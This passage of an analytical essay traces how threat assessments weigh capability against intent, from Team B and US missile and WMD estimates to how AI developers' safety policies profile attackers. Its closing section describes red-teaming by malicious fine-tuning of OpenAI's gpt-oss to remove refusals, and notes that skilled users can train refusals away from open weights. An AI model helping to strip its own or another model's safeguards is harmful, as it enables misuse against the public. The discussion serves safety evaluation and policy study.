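| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| Accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19 missiles | Better than the agencies thought | Team B had overstated it |
| Mobile missiles | The Soviets could quickly convert the medium-range SS-20 to reach America | They converted none |
| Missile defense | Mobile equipment could add up to a significant defense | The Soviets fielded no mobile system |
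| Non-acoustic submarine detection | Possibly already in use | The threat did not appear |
| Military spending | Civilian needs would not restrain it in the foreseeable future | Moscow had just cut back the rate of spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

The panel on missiles made the mistake about accuracy. In September 1976 Roland Herbst told the other panels that his group had no data on the quality of the guidance systems in the SS-18 and SS-19. The group still believed that Soviet instruments were better than the official estimate assumed. Accuracy mattered because a missile has to land very close to a hardened silo to destroy it. The exaggerated figures added to American fears of a "window of vulnerability," a period in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most US land-based missiles.

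Team B's mistake about spending is more complicated. Earlier in 1976 the CIA had roughly doubled its estimate of the Soviet military budget, partly because of a source who had seen the actual budget. Team B treated the new figure as confirmation that the armed forces had an almost absolute first claim on Soviet resources. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld explained it differently to President Ford in May. According to the State Department notes, he said that the agencies had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that "it makes no difference in their force strength." The Soviets had the same weapons as in the earlier estimate, but were paying about twice as much for them as the CIA had thought. This suggests that Soviet leaders cared a great deal about military power, but also that the burden on the economy was heavier than the agencies had thought, which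 was a reason to expect them to slow down.

The agencies did not notice the slowdown either. In their January 1977 estimate, they described two decades of steady growth in Soviet military programs and expected that growth to continue.

Team B's claims about doctrine were better supported. In the same estimate, the agencies agreed that the Soviets had never accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that a fixed level of retaliatory force is enough to keep the peace. But they added that Soviet leaders recognized mutual deterrence as a fact that would be very hard to change. Team B gave little weight to this distinction, although a general can plan to win a nuclear war even when his government believes nobody would win it.

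### The verdicts

The first official review was fairly sympathetic. In February 1977, staff of the Director of Central Intelligence went through the estimates back to 1960 and drafted *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977). They upheld the charge of mirror-imaging and agreed that the agencies made too little effort to understand Soviet motives. For example, analysts who had studied how the Soviet rocket forces developed out of the artillery might have expected Moscow to want more missiles than its rival, not just as many. They put some of the blame on the agencies' customers, because the Pentagon seemed satisfied with detailed accounts of Soviet forces, and the White House and State Department had shown little interest in the agencies' views on Soviet policy.

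But the reviewers thought Team B's own account of Soviet aims was "asserted, not documented." They also found that the agencies had reached their conclusions about submarine detection and beam weapons through analysis, not by assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans. Later events support both parts of the reviewers' verdict. Team B correctly identified a weakness in the agencies' method, but it replaced their unstated assumption about Soviet aims with one it stated openly and did not test.

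A year later the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence assessed the procedure but declined to say who had been right about the Soviets. It approved of outside reviews and thought the two technical panels had been useful. But it said the panel on objectives had been chosen in a way that "predetermined" the result, and had spent much of its time criticizing old estimates when it was supposed to be writing alternatives to the new one. The committee criticized the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known authorities. Details had leaked to the press, and the *New York Times* reported that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees," which the committee said was incorrect. Garthoff also thinks the direct effect was small, though he believes Team B encouraged the military dissenters and made the CIA more guarded about Soviet aims.

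Three senators on the committee added separate views. Gary Hart called the experiment little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He accepted that worst-case analysis had some value, but wanted the director's estimate to describe what was likely to happen. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why past estimates had misled people should naturally consist of people who had disagreed with those estimates. He said a similar panel in 1962 would have been made up of skeptics about the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected to the committee's whole approach, arguing that nobody can judge the quality of two rival estimates without asking which is more accurate.

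Wallop had a point, and Moynihan proposed a fair way to act on it, which was to judge each side's reasoning by how well it predicted and explained events. Both sides failed that test, the agencies with their missile forecasts in the 1960s and Team B over the decade after the dispute.

Later judgments have mostly been harsher. Garthoff called the exercise ill conceived and thought the country had needed a more imaginative "Team C," since within ten years the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was offering deep cuts in arms. Hardly anyone in 1976 foresaw that, so it is a hard standard to hold Team B to. In *Killing Detente* (1998), a history of the episode, the former arms control official Anne Cahn treated it as an attack by the political right on the CIA and détente. She has also said that Team B's specific claims about weapons were all wrong.

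Pipes was still defending the panel in 2003, when he said it had dealt with only one problem, whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from mutual assured destruction, and that the answer had since proved to be yes. This is a reasonable defense of what the report says about doctrine. But evidence about doctrine does not establish the report's other claims, that Moscow was committed to "global Soviet hegemony" and that it might feel strong enough within ten years to challenge vital Western interests by force.

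### What the later estimates relied on

In a 2013 article and a 2014 book, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined what evidence American officials used to assess Soviet intentions between 1977 and 1980. The intelligence agencies relied mainly on Soviet military capabilities, while President Carter and his closest advisers gave more weight to other evidence, including Soviet actions abroad and their own impressions of Soviet leaders. Yarhi-Milo attributes the agencies' preference partly to their organization, since they had the staff and equipment to follow weapons closely and trusted what they knew best.

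The agencies were therefore writing about Soviet aims, as Team B had wanted, but were still inferring them largely from the weapons. A planner who measures a threat by multiplying capability by intent, but estimates intent from the number of missiles, counts the same missiles twice, because a larger force raises both terms.

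## What became of the rule after the Cold War?

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the countries that most worried American planners had few long-range weapons or none. Analysts now had to judge what North Korea, Iran and Iraq might one day build, sometimes before those governments had decided, rather than what the owners of a large, visible force meant to do with it. Officials tried several ways of weighing capability and intent in these judgments, and two of the resulting disputes were about whether to go to war.

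### Missiles that nobody had built yet

In November 1995 US intelligence agencies finished NIE 95-19, an estimate for officials deciding whether North America needed missile defenses. In the declassified text, the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), they predicted that no country other than the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to reach Canada or the 48 contiguous states within 15 years.

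The agencies rated 18 countries on technical capability, economic resources and motivation, so they openly took intent into account. India, Israel and Japan could each have built an ICBM in as little as five years, while North Korea would probably have needed more than 15 to build one that reached the 48 contiguous states. A planner who followed the capabilities rule strictly would have ranked Japan as a greater danger than North Korea. The agencies set India, Israel and Japan aside because they were not hostile and were unlikely to spend the money. By contrast, Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, had once said publicly that he wanted an ICBM "to attack New York," but his program had produced only unguided rockets with a range of about 200 kilometers.

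Some members of Congress accused the agencies of playing down the threat for political reasons, and Congress ordered an outside review. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, led the panel, whose members included Jasper Welch, a veteran of Team B. Their report, the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), found no political interference. The panel thought the technical case was even stronger than the agencies had made it, since China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs. But they considered the neglect of motives perhaps the most important weakness, because the kind of missile a country needs depends on how it wants to use it. Iraq, for example, would need much better guidance to hit a military base near Tehran than to hit Tehran.

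The panel also accused the agencies of inconsistency. The agencies had ignored motive when they discussed ICBMs, because the technology was out of reach, but they dismissed cruise missiles fired from ships near the coast, which were feasible, because they saw no good reason for anyone to use them. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, since an analyst can rule out a threat by showing that either capability or intent is close to zero. But the agencies had plenty of technical evidence about ICBMs and very little evidence about motives for a cruise missile attack. GAO (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, objected instead that the agencies had worded their main judgment with complete certainty, despite the gaps they admitted elsewhere.

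In July 1998 another outside group, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, took a different approach. Donald Rumsfeld chaired it, and Paul Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B, was a member. The commissioners estimated that North Korea and Iran could each inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to build an ICBM, and Iraq within ten. They did not try to predict when North Korea or Iran would make that decision, and they warned that Washington might not know about it for several of those years.

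Even this forecast relied on judgments about intent. The commissioners focused on countries they had "particular reason to be concerned" about and asserted that North Korea and Iran each placed "a high priority on threatening U.S. territory." According to the Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, commentators then assumed that the new missile powers had already decided to build ICBMs, which would mean the five years had already begun.

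A government can use a figure like this only if it also knows how long its own defense will take. Suppose an adversary needs five years after deciding, and the United States notices the decision after two, leaving three years to respond. If the defense takes two years to build, the government can wait for evidence of a decision. If it takes eight, the government has to start before the adversary decides, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the decision is.

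In a letter excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*, General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a senator on 24 August 1998 that the chiefs remained confident the warning would be long enough. A week later North Korea fired a Taepo Dong-1 rocket to try to launch a satellite. The rocket's third stage failed, but American analysts had not known before the launch that it had one.

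### "Could" and "likely"

US intelligence agencies combined the two approaches in September 1999. *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) reported both what each country "could" do by 2015 and what it was "likely" to do. In *Statement for the Record to the Senate Subcommittee on International Security*, Walpole (2000), who had overseen the estimate, said that earlier intelligence reports had covered only the most likely developments, that the Rumsfeld Commission had covered only the possible ones, and that an honest analysis needed both.

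The distinction between "could" and "likely" only roughly matches the one between capability and intent. At a hearing on the next estimate, printed as the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-467*, a senator explained that "could" dates reflected a country's technical, industrial and economic capabilities, while "likely" dates also allowed for technical problems, political developments and economic delays. A "likely" date therefore reflects more than a government's intentions.

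| Country | What it "could" do, as of 1999 | What was "likely" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Test a Taepo Dong-2 at any time | A test in 1999, unless politics delayed it | A failed test in 2006; first successful ICBM test in 2017 |
| Iran | Test a light ICBM within a few years and a heavier one in 2005–2010 | Analysts ranged from "very likely before 2015" to less than an even chance | A satellite launch in 2009; no known ICBM test by 2015 |
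| Iraq | Test a light ICBM within a few years and a heavier one in 2005–2010, with foreign help | Analysts ranged from likely before 2015 to unlikely | No test; the United States overthrew the government in 2003 |

The "could" forecasts gave dates well ahead of events, but the outcomes do not refute them, because a country that could have tested a missile may have chosen not to. North Korea announced a moratorium on long-range tests in September 1999 and kept to it until 2006. The agencies had allowed for a political delay in their "likely" forecast. On Iran, the analysts who gave less than an even chance were right. NIE 95-19 also did well, since by the end of 2010 no hostile country outside the declared nuclear powers had successfully tested a missile that could reach the 48 states.

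The "could" judgments also did little to distinguish one country from another. Walpole told senators that North Korea, Iran and Iraq could all test ICBMs in every five-year period from 2001 to 2015. Only the "likely" judgments separated North Korea, which had a rocket almost ready, from Iraq, which was under sanctions. Some of the analysts had complained in the estimate itself that giving so much attention to what could happen would make implausible developments look more credible than they were.

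The agencies also made the threat look closer by changing their definitions. They now dated it from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, which by their own account made the forecast dates a few years earlier. Cirincione, in *Prepared statement*, told senators that the new findings resulted more from lowered criteria than from new missiles. The agencies also assumed no major political or economic changes abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) warned that this might exaggerate the danger from developing countries and understate the danger from existing arsenals.

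Still, North Korea did eventually build the missiles. The United States put its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, about 13 years before North Korea showed that it had an ICBM. If it had waited for a successful test, it would have had no interceptors ready in 2017. The agencies had also predicted that countries developing missiles would find ways around American defenses. North Korea unveiled another ICBM, the Hwasong-20, in 2025. *How North Korea’s newest ‘hypersonic’ missile could foil adversary defenses* (Panda, 2026) describes an October 2026 launch of a maneuverable missile that could make interception even harder.

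### Planning without a named enemy

Rumsfeld became defense secretary in 2001, and that September the Pentagon adopted what it called a capabilities-based approach in its Quadrennial Defense Review, a regular review of strategy for Congress. The Pentagon reasoned that nobody could know which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but that it could anticipate how an enemy might fight, for example by surprise or deception, and build forces to match.

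The new approach left out the enemy's identity as well as its intentions. Under the older capabilities rule, Kehm's commander did not know what the enemy intended, but he knew which army he was facing and where.

This made sense because weapons often stay in service for 30 years or more, while a country's enemies can change much faster. The agencies had pointed out in 1999 that Iraq had shared interests with the United States only 15 years earlier.

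A critical essay in USNI News argued that the approach had removed strategy from military planning. If planners don't specify which country they might fight, the enemy has no geography, allies, objectives or preferred way of fighting, so they end up comparing one set of weapons with another without considering where they would be used. The essay's best example is a short-range stealth fighter, which would be very useful in Europe, where NATO had plenty of protected airfields. In a war with China, American fighters would have few bases within reach, and Chinese missiles could destroy them, so range and payload would matter much more than stealth.

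Abbot Smith's definition of capabilities includes distances and bases, so a list of weapons that an unnamed enemy might own does not describe capabilities.

Other parts of the essay are weaker. It blames the approach for failing to deter al-Qaeda, Russia, China and others, but doesn't show that a different planning method would have deterred them. It also praises AirLand Battle, a US Army doctrine from the early 1980s for fighting Soviet forces in Central Europe. The Army instead used the resulting force against Iraq in 1991, and won easily. That suggests planning against a particular enemy can produce useful forces even when the planners pick the wrong one. In 2018 the Pentagon returned to naming its main rivals, China and Russia, in its National Defense Strategy.

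### Iraq: filling in the weapons from the motive

NIE 95-19 said that Iraq "remains intent" on obtaining nuclear weapons, which Saddam Hussein saw as crucial to dominating the region. Three years later the Rumsfeld Commission wrote that Iraq had kept the skills to rebuild its weapons programs. In October 2002 the agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The assessments had moved from what Saddam wanted, to what he could do, to what he had already done. But United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, and the agencies had little reliable evidence from the years since.

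The White House published the estimate's main findings and a CIA paper drawn from it, and both became central to the argument in Congress for war. After the invasion, American forces found no such stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons program. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about these weapons.

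The commission thought analysts had been too attached to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, and most of the agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's specialists said the tubes were probably for something else, and they turned out to be for rockets. Yet the department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Analysts also saw more tanker trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites, partly because satellites had begun photographing those sites more often. When analysts found nothing, they could attribute that to Iraqi concealment.

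The agencies had reasons for their assumptions. Saddam had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors, and in 1991 he had been closer to a nuclear bomb than the agencies had realized. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that he had hoped to resume his weapons programs once sanctions ended. The agencies were partly right about his aims, even though they badly misjudged what weapons he had.

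In the threat formula, this error counts intent twice. Suppose an analyst puts Saddam's intent at 0.9. If the direct evidence supports a capability of only 0.2, the threat is 0.18. If the analyst has little evidence and assumes Saddam must have weapons because he wants them so badly, capability also becomes 0.9 and the threat rises to 0.81. Members of Congress could have caught this error if the agencies had reported separately how sure they were that Saddam wanted the weapons and how little recent evidence they had that he possessed them.

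### Iran: a halted program and a growing capacity

U.S. intelligence agencies tried to be more careful with Iran. In 2005 they judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that it had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003. They added that Iran was at least keeping the option open and that "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons." The Carnegie Endowment (2007) called the distinction between intentions and capabilities a fundamental tenet of threat assessment.

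The agencies used "nuclear weapons program" to mean weapon design and secret work on uranium. A footnote excluded Iran's declared enrichment, although enrichment mattered most for timing. In *The 2007 NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a case study for the CIA, Treverton (2013) points out that Iran's progress toward a bomb depended mainly on how fast it accumulated nuclear material, because designing the weapon was comparatively well understood. The agencies had not changed their estimate of when Iran could have enough material for a bomb, which was possibly 2009 but more likely between 2010 and 2015.

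Hardly anyone noticed. President George W. Bush released the main findings within days, and news coverage focused on the opening words about a halt. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory," and Bush complained that support for new sanctions had faded. The agencies had put the halt first because their own rules required them to highlight changed judgments, and because they were writing for officials who already knew about the enrichment. Treverton thinks they should have begun by warning readers what the estimate left out.

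Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, later suggested showing how much each question mattered as well as how sure the agencies were of the answer. In a pie chart of what Washington wanted to know, "Is Iran enriching?" would get a larger slice than "Is Iran weaponizing?" This would have helped, because the 2007 estimate separated capability from intent without showing which was more worrying.

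The finding about the halt held up, and intelligence chiefs repeated it until at least 2012. The causes of the halt were less certain. The agencies credited international pressure, while Henry Kissinger suggested that the American invasion of neighboring Iraq had frightened Iran. If Kissinger was right, Iran might have grown bolder as the United States struggled there. Critics also asked how quickly the agencies would notice a restart, since they had taken four years to detect the halt.

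### The strikes on Iran

The question of whether to plan against capabilities or intentions arose again in 2025 over Iran's nuclear program. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the program he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. By mid-May the stockpile included more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to the level of about 90% typical of weapons.

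Israel attacked Iran in June, saying Iran had recently taken steps toward making a weapon. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. President Trump said that he did not care what Gabbard had told Congress and that he thought Iran was very close to having a bomb.

Gabbard's testimony could support either policy. Opponents of an attack could point out that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. Supporters could answer that, once it decided, Iran might need only weeks to enrich enough uranium for one, although a usable weapon would take longer. A government choosing between them also had to estimate whether it would detect a decision in time to act, which Gabbard's two findings did not settle. The Rumsfeld Commission and the Joint Chiefs had disagreed about much the same question in 1998, but the warning time at issue then was years.

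After the fighting resumed in 2026, the agencies changed their view of Iranian intentions. In July they judged that the new supreme leader wanted a nuclear warhead that would fit on a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump just turbocharged Iran's nuclear ambitions in a big way* (2026), summarizing a *New York Times* report, contrasts this with Trump's main reason for the war, to keep Iran from getting a bomb. Western officials had already concluded that the risk of a secret weapons effort was higher than before the 2025 strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*.

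A strike can change both capability and intent, the two terms of the threat formula. If Iran's capability were 0.8 and its intent 0.1, the threat would be their product, 0.08. Bombing that halved the capability would reduce the threat as long as intent stayed below 0.2. If intent rose to 0.4, the threat would double to 0.16.

The 2026 reports suggest that something like this may have happened, but they are weak evidence that the strikes caused it. Iran also changed leaders, and Mojtaba Khamenei might have wanted a bomb anyway, in which case it was better that he inherited damaged facilities. The assessments reached the public through the press, so it is unclear how confident the agencies were, or whether "seeks" a warhead means that he has ordered one or only that he would like one. The agencies drew that distinction carefully in 2007.

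Some of the US intelligence agencies' judgments about Iran's intentions covered only the next few weeks, which makes them easier to check. In June the CIA director warned Trump and other officials that Iran was unwilling to make nuclear concessions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran unwilling to make nuclear concessions, CIA director warns, citing US intelligence*. Trump announced a deal anyway, but by late July American forces were striking Iran. The agencies then judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In early September they still thought Iran was determined to continue the war, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

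Meanwhile Iran's capability had become harder to measure, because international inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to attack. Without inspections, analysts may be tempted to infer what is inside from what they think Iran's leaders want, as they did with Iraq in 2002.

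## How do AI developers sort attackers when they decide on release?

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model can test it for months but doesn't know who will use it. This is roughly the opposite of the problem facing an analyst trying to work out what is inside Pickaxe Mountain. Large developers usually deal with the uncertainty about users by imagining an attacker with a certain level of skill and resources, and measuring how much the model would help. Their policies rarely account for how many such people would try to misuse the model, though several policies address motive in other ways.

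### From a harm to a decision

Companies describe the procedure in frontier safety policies, which set out in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections.

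OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the steps fit together. OpenAI first chooses which harms to track. A harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. There must also be a plausible way for a model to cause it, and it must be something people could not already cause with older tools. Two of the categories OpenAI tracks are cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

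A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a "novice," meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do the technical work without human intervention.

The next step is measurement. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a paper written at Tsinghua University, describes three common methods. Developers give the model automated tests, ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, or run trials in which only some participants have the model. In one trial, published in March 2026, novices who had several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as those who had only ordinary internet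 search.

That is a large effect on answering questions, but someone who can answer four times as many is not necessarily four times as likely to carry out an attack, which also takes materials, practical skill and time. A developer has to judge how well a test score predicts performance in an actual attempt.

The result also depends on what the developer compares the model with. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline in its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Suppose a novice would succeed 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 4% with models already on the market, and 5% with a new one. The new model raises the novice's chance of success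 by three percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but by only one compared with models already on the market.

Finally, the developer compares the result with the threshold and decides whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. A developer may still sell a closed model that crosses a threshold, with extra protections. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company placed a model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time in September 2026 and said the model would need stronger safeguards. A company can also keep a model from the general public. Zhang notes that Anthropic did this with Mythos because of concerns about cyberattacks.

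The developer of an open-weight model has fewer choices. OpenAI lists three claims it might make about protection against malicious users: the model reliably refuses to help them, monitoring catches them in time, or the people with access won't misuse it. Publishing the weights rules out the last two, and anyone with enough skill can train the refusals away, so the release decision depends mostly on what the model can do.

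The claim about people with access is a judgment about their intent, so OpenAI's policy allows for such judgments. But the company can act on them only while it controls who uses the model.

### Which attackers the policies describe

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the policies of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. The paper covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The descriptions vary in precision. Magic, a small AI company, described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and a million dollars of computing. Other companies wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced." Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe the attackers.

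Zhang argues that a test result means little until the developer specifies the attacker. If one company's "novice" has a biology degree and another's has none, the two may report different uplift for equally dangerous models. Zhang also points out that many policies promise realistic testing, but nobody can check that promise without knowing which attackers the tests are supposed to simulate.

Some of the policies have changed since the editions Zhang surveyed. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google published version 3.1 on 17 April. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February, while Zhang quoted the 2025 edition. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, is the version Zhang used. OpenAI's framework is from April 2025, and the company was preparing a replacement in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety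 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

| Developer | Skill and resources | Where motive comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The team should be "realistic for real-world threat actors" |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; experts | "Terror events by non-state actors" |
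| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Past attempts at misuse can affect how strong the safeguards must be |
| Meta | State and non-state actors with high or low skill | "Incentivized adversaries" |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert actors, in the 2025 edition | "An actor seeking to develop and deploy" a weapon |

Anthropic comes closest to defining attackers by skill and resources alone. Its threshold for known types of weapon describes attackers only as having a technical background. The version that Zhang surveyed gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of attackers who might develop new types. The July version refers instead to a "well-resourced team," which a footnote describes as a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs.

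Even this description involves some judgment about motive. Many universities and drug companies have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, but Anthropic presumably does not mean them. To call such a team a realistic threat, Anthropic has to believe that some group with those resources might want a weapon.

Most of the other words about motive have little effect on the assessment. According to Zhang, Meta wants its testers to model "competent, incentivized adversaries." G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, similarly writes of a "determined actor." These companies assume that the attacker wants to do harm and then measure what that attacker could achieve, so the result doesn't depend on how many such attackers exist. In effect, they treat intent as if it were at its maximum, as a strict follower of the capabilities rule would.

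OpenAI goes slightly further in its policy and says it expects crossing the High threshold to significantly increase the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. The size of the increase would depend on how many people with a basic technical background want to carry out such an attack. OpenAI doesn't estimate that number, and the threshold applies whatever it is.

Google makes the most use of intent, but only after a model has crossed a threshold. It then assesses the risk that remains with its safeguards in place, and may consider, among other factors, how likely past data suggest attempted misuse is. If few people have tried, the safeguards "would not have to be so strong." The policy does not specify how few attempts would justify weaker safeguards. Records of past attempts are likely to come mainly from services that companies can monitor, so they may miss people who use open-weight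 models on their own machines.

Google also normally recommends strong protection against theft of such a model's weights. It allows an exception if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks." Google cannot make that comparison without at least a rough idea of how likely an attack is. Meta says its standards apply to both open and closed releases, and it plans to update its published risk assessment if it opens a previously closed model.

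### Six attributes and no motive

To replace vague labels such as "well-resourced," Zhang proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes. Each attribute has four or five levels.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types requests into an existing service | Achieves things with AI that specialists had thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery and original work |
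| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution with a hundred or more members |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities in sustained use |
| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million |
| Time horizon | Less than a day | Six months or more |

A complete profile gives a level for each attribute. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalized graduate researcher who works alone, knows the field well and has several months, but has little money and little experience with AI. Another is a criminal group of five that has more money and more skill with AI, but knows less about its targets and wants a quick payoff. The two would need different kinds of help from a model, even though both could be called "moderately capable." A test of a model's factual knowledge would be a poor measure of the danger from the researcher,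 who already has most of that knowledge and might benefit more from help with planning.

This improves on the labels in the policies because testers can use it to decide whom to recruit, how long to give them and how much to spend. Readers can also use it to see when two companies have tested for different attackers.

Motive is not one of the six attributes. Zhang gives no explicit reason for leaving it out, but the omission follows from the paper's definition of its subject as the "capacities" that would help adversaries use AI systems to cause harm. The descriptions of the two examples include the words "radicalized" and "financially motivated", but these don't affect the scores. A five-person security firm that tests its clients' defenses could have almost the same profile as the criminal group.

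This omission is reasonable in a profile used to design a test, since the model would help the firm and the criminals about equally. It matters more if a developer uses the profile to decide on release, because the firm's use is a benefit and the criminals' use is a harm.

Sorting attackers by capability still brings in some information about motive. Zhang defines the time horizon as how long an actor pursues a harmful objective, including preparation. Almost anyone physically able to work on a project for a day could work on it for six months, and whether they do depends largely on how much they want the result. A developer that assigns an attacker a long time horizon therefore assumes that the attacker is strongly committed.

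Zhang based the financial levels on what real attackers spent. A study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found nearly all cost less than the equivalent of $50,000 today. At the other extreme, the chemical weapons program of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. Because these figures come from people who did try to attack, they also give some evidence about which levels attackers most often fall into, but Zhang uses them only to set the boundaries between levels.

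### Attackers who have to steal the model

Some of the policies also draw on an earlier set of attacker levels, which RAND, an American research organization, published in 2024 in a report on protecting model weights from theft. As Zhang summarizes them, the five "operational capacity" levels are:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who take an opportunity when they see one
3. criminal hacking groups, and insiders at the company
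4. institutions with leading hacking abilities, running a standard operation
5. the very best of those institutions, running an operation they treat as a top priority

RAND describes each level of attacker by the number of people and their knowledge, equipment, money and time. The second level, for example, is one person who is proficient in information security and has personal equipment, a few weeks and up to $10,000.

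These tiers are mostly based on capability alone, but the difference between the top two is partly motive. An intelligence service that could mount a top-priority operation can also mount a standard one, and which one a developer faces depends on how badly the service's government wants the model.

RAND matched its attacker levels with security levels for developers to aim at. Anthropic suggests protection roughly in line with RAND's fourth security level for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. It adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Under its recommendations for highly capable models, companies bound by such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Many of those companies would have the skill to attempt a theft, so this recommendation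 relies on a judgment about what they would do.

The security levels suit a closed model, because an attacker who wants unrestricted use of it has to break into the developer's systems first. Google relies on this in its policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It expects attackers with low to medium resources to gain the most from a dangerous model, but thinks they are unlikely to be as capable of stealing one as a cybercrime syndicate. It therefore recommends less protection than it would if they were.

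Open release removes this barrier, because the people who would gain most from the model can download it without any skill at theft. An amateur who would fail at RAND's first level gets the same file as an intelligence service. Because the levels cover money, time and number of people, they can still help a developer guess what an attacker could do with the weights, but not who could get them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

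Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it ran tests to estimate how dangerous the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, could become in the hands of a capable attacker. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the tests in a paper on the worst-case risks of open-weight models.

Testing the model as published would have revealed little, because it would often have refused to help. The researchers therefore trained it further, as an attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser and another on hacking puzzles in a programming environment, trying to make each as capable as they could. Then they compared both versions with OpenAI's closed models and other companies' open-weight models.

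The attacker in this study has a large budget and access to training methods as good as OpenAI's own. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs one to ten million dollars, far more than a lone amateur could afford. Assuming such an attacker was still sensible for a policy concerned with novices, because one skilled group could pay for the training and publish the modified model, which a novice would then only have to download.

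Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had not rated High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High either. The researchers also found that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to the decision to release it.

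Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which were already open, did about as well as gpt-oss. So there was fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already get, but weaker evidence that it was far from dangerous. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had begun treating another of its closed systems, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology as a precaution.

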